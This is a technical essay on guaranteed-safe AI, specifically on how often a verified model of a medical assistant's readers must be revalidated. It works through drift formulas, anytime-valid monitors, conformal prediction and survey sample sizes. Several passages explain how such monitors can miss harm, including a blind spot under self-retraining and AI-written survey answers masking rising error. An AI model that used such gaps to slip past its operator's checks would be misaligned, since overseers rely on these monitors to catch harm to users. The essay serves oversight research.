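Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have sometimes envisioned much larger models. ARIA's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2024) predicts that people will eventually build auditable models that comprehensively capture the physical phenomena and "social affordances" that human flourishing depends on.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that anything close to this is possible soon. Mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, so applying them to the world requires someone to model the world correctly. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the tool could only show that the software was free of certain internal faults. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the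 risk of failure in Mars missions, so the proof didn't cover most of the risk.

Dickson thinks people are harder still to model. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot that could serve as misinformation might post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so it isn't clear whose minds the model should include. It is also unclear what counts as misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. And users given a proof about an online chatbot can't confirm that the proof describes the system they are talking to.

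Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper that introduced guaranteed-safe AI, has replied to Dickson and other critics that an inexact model can support a guarantee if it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do and some things it wouldn't. For example, a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature. Dickson had argued that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body for years. Ammann answers that checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell is enough to rule out infection. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. The referral to a pharmacist has the same drawback, because its safety depends on giving up useful answers.

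Ammann also argues that guarantees can cover short periods, after which the operator must verify the system again or shut it down. In the meantime, a monitor can compare the world with the model's predictions and switch to a safer backup if they diverge.

This is a good reply about viruses and machines, but Ammann doesn't extend it to chatbots. She thinks natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety, and that her approach is less suited to cases where outcomes depend on what individual people do, unless those actions average out in large numbers. She and Dickson are therefore closer on reader models than their disagreement suggests.

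That exception doesn't cover the percentage of readers an assistant misleads, even though this percentage is an average over many people. Differences between individuals largely cancel out in a large audience, but a change that affects most readers in the same direction, such as growing trust in AI, does not.

A monitor would also work less well for readers than for machines. Sensors on a robot can show within a fraction of a second that it is no longer behaving as its model predicts. In the assistant's logs, a misled reader looks like any other, so the operator would learn of the problem only by following up with readers or checking medical records. By then, the assistant might have been over its limit for months.

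## How often a verified reader model would need revalidation

If the operator learns of a problem only after the assistant has passed its limit, the assistant has already misled too many people. The operator therefore needs a deadline for rechecking the reader model, even if nothing seems wrong.

### The validity interval

Suppose the operator offers parents a version of the medical assistant with a stricter limit, so that it may mislead at most 1% of them. The verifier has established a bound of 0.6%, and the operator has good evidence that the true share rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a month. The guarantee then lasts four months. In general, it lasts

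(τ − u)/Δ months,

where u is the validated bound, τ is the permitted limit and Δ is the largest possible drift per month. (In Google's learning curves, τ stood for a time constant.)

The bound u has to allow for sampling error. If the operator tested 5,000 parents and the assistant misled 0.6% of them, the true share could plausibly be as high as 0.78%. That leaves a margin of 0.22 points and an interval of about two months. A larger validation study of 20,000 parents would lower the upper limit to 0.69% and lengthen the interval to about three months.

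Δ is harder to estimate because all the data come from the past and readers could change faster in the coming months, so an average of earlier rates isn't enough. The operator may do better by setting an upper bound on how fast a specific behavior changes. In the earlier example of specific doses, the share of readers who don't check rises by at most 2 points a month, and the assistant misleads 4% of them but 0.5% of those who check. The overall share misled therefore rises by at most 0.07 points a month. If that share starts at 1.55% and the limit is 2%, the guarantee lasts a little over six months.

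A constant Δ is too pessimistic if people adapt to an update and then stop. An update that sets off a learning curve like Google's, eventually adding 0.3 points, will never use up a margin of 0.4 on its own, but two or three such updates in a year could.

The formula suits gradual drift. For sudden failures, the earlier formula (1 − ε)^n fits better, but the daily chance of an error, ε, may grow as the validation data get older. If it starts at ε₀ and grows by g a day, the chance of getting through n days without an error is roughly

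exp(−ε₀ · n − g · n²/2).

The table compares a constant ε of 0.001 with one that starts there and grows by 0.00001 a day.

| Days since validation | Constant ε | Growing ε |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | 97% |
| 90 | 91% | 88% |
| 180 | 84% | 71% |
| 365 | 69% | 36% |

The two columns are the same after a month but very different after a year, because the growth term depends on the square of time. An operator who wanted at least 90% confidence would need to revalidate after 105 days in the first case and 76 days in the second. If each check brought ε back to 0.001, checking every quarter would raise the second column's figure for the year from 36% to 59%.

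### Few recent answers or many old ones

To revalidate, the operator needs data on how readers respond now. A few recent answers give a noisy estimate, while a large collection includes answers from readers as they used to be. In Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, the error from using the latest n observations is about

√(d/n) + nΔ,

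where Δ is now the drift per observation and d measures how flexible the set of candidate models is. The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the error from outdated data.

If d = 1 and Δ = 0.00001, the error is about 0.07 with 200 observations and 0.11 with 10,000. The best window is (1/(2Δ))^(2/3), or about 1,360 observations, which gives an error of about 0.04. If ten readers a day answer a follow-up question, this window covers four and a half months, and readers drift by 0.3 points a month. Collecting answers eight times as fast would halve both the error and the number of days in the window.

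An error of 4 points is far too large for the parents' assistant, but the formula gives a rough worst case. Sampling error is smaller for rare outcomes, at about 0.1/√n when the assistant misleads 1% of readers. With a drift of 0.1 points a month and ten answers a day, the best window gives an error of about 0.6 points, which is still more than the 0.4-point margin. To reduce the error to 0.2 points, the operator would need about 270 answers a day, using only those from the last three weeks.

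Refitting a complicated model takes more data than checking it. With d = 100 and the original drift of 0.00001, the best window grows to 6,300 observations and the error rises to 0.19. An operator might therefore have enough recent data to discover that a reader model is out of date, but not enough to replace it.

Mazzetto and Upfal trace research on this trade-off from Helmbold and Long's work in 1991 to a 1998 result by Long, in which the best achievable error is proportional to the cube root of dΔ. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the square root applies instead if some candidate model always matches the responses exactly. For d = 1 and Δ = 0.00001, the error would then be about 0.003 instead of 0.02, ignoring constants. The square root can also apply when responses contain only a limited amount of random noise,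 but for one common kind of model, Ma and colleagues give evidence that no fast algorithm can achieve that error. Readers don't follow any simple rule exactly, so the cube root is safer for planning.

The early methods required knowing Δ in advance. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) gave error bounds for drift that speeds up and slows down. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling the window until the results from the longer and shorter windows differ by more than chance would explain. It does almost as well as a method that is given the drift in advance. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) refines the choice of window by estimating the sampling error from the data.

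*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) applies a similar idea to estimating the current error of a fixed model, which is what revalidation requires. The method compares each window of recent data with all the shorter ones. Suppose the assistant misled 1.0% of last month's respondents but 0.7% of those from the last six months. If chance could explain the difference, the method favors the larger sample. If not, it relies on last month's data. After a single sudden change, it does about as well as it would if the operator knew when the change happened.

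But these methods adapt only to drift that has already happened. An operator can use them to decide how many old answers to use today, but they don't predict how fast readers will change next month, so they don't supply the Δ in the validity interval.

### Monitoring between scheduled checks

The operator may want to test new data before the interval ends, but repeating ordinary statistical tests raises the chance of a false alarm. Even if readers never changed, an operator who tested a fresh sample every month at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^12).

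Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that the operator can check as often as they like. It raises an alarm when

lower limit on the error since deployment > upper limit on the error at validation + tolerance.

The lower limit stays valid however often someone checks it, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance. The test is designed to ignore changes in readers that don't make the predictions worse. It also works if responses arrive late or in batches.

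When readers keep drifting, however, the test checks the average error since deployment, which lags behind the current error. If the share of misled parents starts at 0.6% and rises by 0.1 points a month, it reaches 1% after four months. The average takes eight months to reach 1%, by which time the current share is 1.4%. The operator can reduce this lag by starting a new test every month and acting on the first alarm. Some false alarms are inevitable, but with a 5% level for each test, the average wait for one is at least 20 months.

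*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes such monitors as gamblers who bet against a model. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes its entire current wealth on each new observation. A bet is fair if its average payoff is at most 1 under every behavior the model allows. If the bets are fair and the model is right, the monitor's wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm set at that level has at most a 5% chance of ever going off.

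Under the model, the parents' assistant misleads at most 1% of readers. One fair bet against this doubles the monitor's wealth for every misled reader and multiplies it by 0.9899 for every other reader. It is fair because, if exactly 1% are misled, the wealth is multiplied on average by 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.9899, which is about 1. If the assistant actually misleads 2% of readers, the wealth reaches 20 after about 770 readers on average. If it misleads 1.2%, even the best bet needs about 15,800 readers.

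Nobody knows the best bet in advance, so Kurečka and colleagues spread the initial wealth over many bets. They prove that, in the long run, this gathers evidence at least as fast as any single bet of the same type. Their method also works for models that allow a set of behaviors, so it could accompany a proof that covers any share of non-checking readers up to 40% and raise an alarm when the share exceeds that limit.

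The monitored reader model should stay fixed between revalidations. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) is about detectors that track the errors of a model that keeps retraining itself. Retraining can reduce the errors before the detector has enough evidence to signal a change, so the operator never learns that readers changed and that the original proof no longer applies.

### Prediction ranges that adjust to drift

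Conformal prediction puts a range around each prediction instead of testing for a change. Suppose a reader model predicts how far a person will trust an answer, from 0 to 100. The operator tests it on 1,000 new readers and finds that 90% of the predictions are off by less than 12 points. A range of 12 points on either side of each prediction should then contain about 90% of future ratings, regardless of how the model works. But this assumes that future readers respond like the ones tested.

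Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculate how much drift can cost. They give each past observation i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and prove that

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the conditions behind observation i and those today, if the observations are independent. If this distance grows by 0.00001 with each observation, 10,000 equally weighted observations could cost up to 10 points of coverage. A promised 90% might then be only 80%. If each observation has 0.999 times the weight of the next one, the loss is at most 2 points. The price is precision, because the weighted data are worth only about 2,000 equally weighted observations. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that coverage can vary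 widely when this effective number is small.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead widen the range after each miss and narrow it slightly after each success. To do this they adjust the target miss rate, αₜ, after each observation:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ).

Here α is the desired miss rate, errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. Over time, the average miss rate approaches α however the data change. Gibbs and Candès used a desired rate of 10% and a γ of 0.005 in their experiments, which guarantees that the average is within 1.8 points of the target after 10,000 observations. They tested the method on stock prices. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, fixed ranges failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the miss rate of the adjusted ranges stayed close to the target.

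Ranges can meet their coverage target on average and still miss too often in some months. However, *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that the average can be controlled too tightly. Even perfect ranges produce runs of misses by chance, so a method that must quickly bring the average back to its target has to make some ranges deliberately too wide or too narrow. Gui and colleagues prove that this makes the ranges meaningfully worse once the permitted deviation after T observations shrinks faster than 1/√T.

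These ranges are most useful to the operator as a warning. If the range needed for 90% coverage grows from 12 points to 18, the reader model has become less accurate since validation. But the ranges require a steady supply of human responses, and a range for individual trust ratings doesn't put an upper bound on the share of readers who are misled.

### The number of people in each check

A standard formula gives the number of people needed to detect a change from a share p₁ to a share p₂ between two survey waves:

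people per wave = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The factor of 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the 5% significance level.

| Change | People per wave |
|---|---|
| 20% to 25% | 1,100 |
| 20% to 21% | 25,600 |
| 0.6% to 1% | 7,800 |
| 0.6% to 0.7% | 101,000 |

The last row is a serious problem for the parents' assistant, whose four-month interval depends on drift of at most 0.1 points a month. Confirming a change that small from one month to the next would take about 101,000 people per wave. With 7,800 people per wave, the operator could reliably detect the rise only once it had used up the whole margin. It may be cheaper to track a more common behavior that causes the errors, such as not checking, and use it to calculate the effect on the share misled.

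Simulated readers can reduce the number of people needed for revalidation but can't replace them entirely. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue that a simulator's success in one setting can't rule out systematic errors in the next. They cite a study of 156 experiments in which language models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. An operator who revalidated with simulated readers alone could conclude that readers had changed when they hadn't.

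Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. The better the simulator predicts individuals, the fewer people are needed. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with people's responses, the best such correction reduces the number needed from the 1,100 in the first row to about 820.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a similar combination for continuous monitoring. In an experiment with a question-answering model, adding synthetic labels to a few human ones made alarms come earlier, and the false alarm rate stayed below the 15% target. But those labels marked whether an answer was correct, which is probably easier to predict than whether a particular reader will believe it.

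### Ordinary change in survey answers

People also give different answers at different times for reasons unrelated to AI. In the Stanford study, participants repeated their answers only 79.5% of the time after two weeks, although few of their attitudes had probably changed. An operator who treated every changed answer as drift would therefore overestimate how much readers had changed.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) uses three retests of real people as baselines. In one, most of 622 online participants answered 14 policy questions again after ten days. In another, most of 1,284 people were asked the same questions about federal spending again in a follow-up survey. The third is the General Social Survey's panel from 2006 to 2008, with a two-year interval. Bang and colleagues point out that differences between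 test and retest include both inconsistent answers and real changes of opinion.

Comparing a short retest with a long one helps to separate real change from inconsistent answering. Suppose answers to a question about trust have a correlation of 0.80 after ten days and 0.60 after two years. If hardly anyone's trust changed in ten days, the first correlation is below 1 mostly because people answer inconsistently. Dividing 0.60 by 0.80 gives an estimate of 0.75 for the correlation between people's underlying trust at the start and two years later.

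Answers can drift even when the correlation between earlier and later ones is perfect. If everyone became 5 points more trusting, the correlation would be 1, but a model fitted to the earlier answers would be wrong by 5 points. The operator therefore has to track averages too. For ordinary opinions, averages can be stable. The 2022 General Social Survey matched the Stanford participants of 2024 about as well as the 2024 survey did, so two years added no detectable error on average.

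Simulated people are a poor substitute for real people in measuring these baselines. Bang and colleagues found that several common ways of making simulated people more varied also made their answers less consistent. With one model, opinions changed about twice as much in a simulated panel as in the real one.

### The measured cases compared

The table applies the validity interval to the changes described in earlier sections, for a reader model that may be wrong by up to 5 percentage points. It assumes each change continued at the average pace shown. A dash means the measurements aren't in percentage points.

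| What changed | How fast | Reversed? | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" in MDPI articles | Up 2.6 points in 2024, down 2.8 in 2025 | Yes | 21 months |
| "Enhance" in MDPI articles | Up 15 points in 2024 | No | 4 months |
| "Delve" in science and technology podcasts | From 44% above the expected level to 15% below in about two years | Yes | – |
| Expressed agreement with a chatbot | Up 5.5 or 7.6 points in four weeks | No, but it may have leveled off | 3 to 4 weeks |
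| Closeness to a chatbot | Up 0.15 scale points per daily session | Not within five days | – |
| Working with Claude instead of delegating to it | Down 10 points in about eight months | Half of it | 4 months |
| Describing a chatbot as a supportive companion | Up 2.1 points in a year | Unknown | 29 months |
| Willingness to click on search ads | Most of the change within about three months | No, it leveled off | – |
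| General Social Survey answers | No added error after two years | – | Over 2 years |

The intervals range from weeks to years, partly because of when the measurements were taken. Measuring "delve" only in 2023 and 2025 would give an interval of 50 years, while measuring it every year gives 21 months, and monthly figures might give less. A change that reverses between two checks can break a guarantee without appearing in the data.

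Some of these behaviors also matter more for safety than others. In the example of specific doses, the guarantee lapses once the share of readers who don't check has risen by about 13 points. That would take seven to nine weeks if the share rose as fast as people's expressed agreement with the chatbot, ten months at the pace at which Claude's users moved toward delegation, and about six years at the pace of the companion descriptions. None of these studies measured how often people check medical answers, so there is no good reason to choose one pace over the others.

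Even the longer estimates may be too short. Agreement with the chatbot rose by less than 8 points in total and may have leveled off after two weeks. If the share of people who don't check followed the same course, it would never rise by the 13 points needed to break the guarantee, although a slower rise that continued for years eventually would.

A single revalidation interval for all reader models would be arbitrary, because it would have to suit both users in their first weeks and users with two years of experience, and both a broad model of opinion and a narrow promise about drug doses. Even for one assistant, the operator might need to revalidate its model monthly for new users and twice a year for experienced ones, if their measured rates of change differ that much.

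### AI-written answers, delays and new releases

Revalidation assumes that the new data come from people. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had online workers summarize scientific abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. AI answers can also contaminate multiple-choice surveys. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the attention checks meant to catch careless or automated answers.

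AI-written answers can hide exactly the change that the operator is looking for. If a is the share of answers that come from an AI, then

measured share = (1 − a) · (share of people misled) + a · (share of AI answers that look misled).

Suppose chatbots follow the medical guidelines closely enough that only 0.1% of their answers look misled. In the first wave, the assistant misleads 0.7% of people and AI writes 10% of the answers. In the second, it misleads 1.0% of people and AI writes 40% of the answers. The measured share of misled answers is 0.64% both times, so the measurement misses the increase. Recruiting more participants from the same source would only make the operator more certain of the wrong figure.

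Banning AI from the survey is only a partial solution. Some real readers would ask a second chatbot about a drug before taking it, so a survey that prevented this would overstate how many people the assistant misleads. The operator needs to distinguish people who have an AI answer the survey for them from people who use one as they would at home. To check the cheaper online answers, the operator could compare them with answers from a small group working under supervision with their usual tools.

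Delay also shortens the interval, because readers begin to drift as soon as they answer, before the verifier has finished. If the parents' survey takes six weeks and the analysis and new proof take two more, about half of the four-month interval has passed before the guarantee takes effect. To avoid a gap, the operator must begin the next survey as soon as that guarantee takes effect, about two months after the last survey began. If drift were 0.2 points a month, the interval would be only two months, and each guarantee would expire about when it was issued. Surveying a few people every day would help, because the newest answers would be only about two weeks old when the guarantee took effect.

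Some events should prompt a check before the scheduled date. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a post on the University of York's website, Zou (2026) argues that safety assurance requires explicit reasoning about the conditions under which a claim remains valid. A reader model's certificate could list events that end it early, such as a major update to the assistant. The list should also include a release by another company, because people bring expectations from one chatbot to the next, and a widely read news story about a dangerous answer.

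An early survey can be much smaller than a full revalidation if it looks only for a large jump. About 350 people per wave are enough to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in the share who don't check, and a rise that large would use up most of the margin for specific doses. The operator needs results from a comparable group surveyed before the release, so these small surveys have to run regularly. Follow-up should continue for several weeks after the release because people may need time to adapt to the new model.

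Usage logs could help the operator decide when to ask more people. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes recent methods that use signs of drift to decide how many cases to audit, and warns that an imprecise upper limit on risk can trigger a fallback even when the system is safe. In this case, a check with too few people might make the assistant refer everyone to a pharmacist unnecessarily. If a check fails and the operator refits the reader model, the updated assistant may change its readers again, so the next check should come sooner than originally scheduled.
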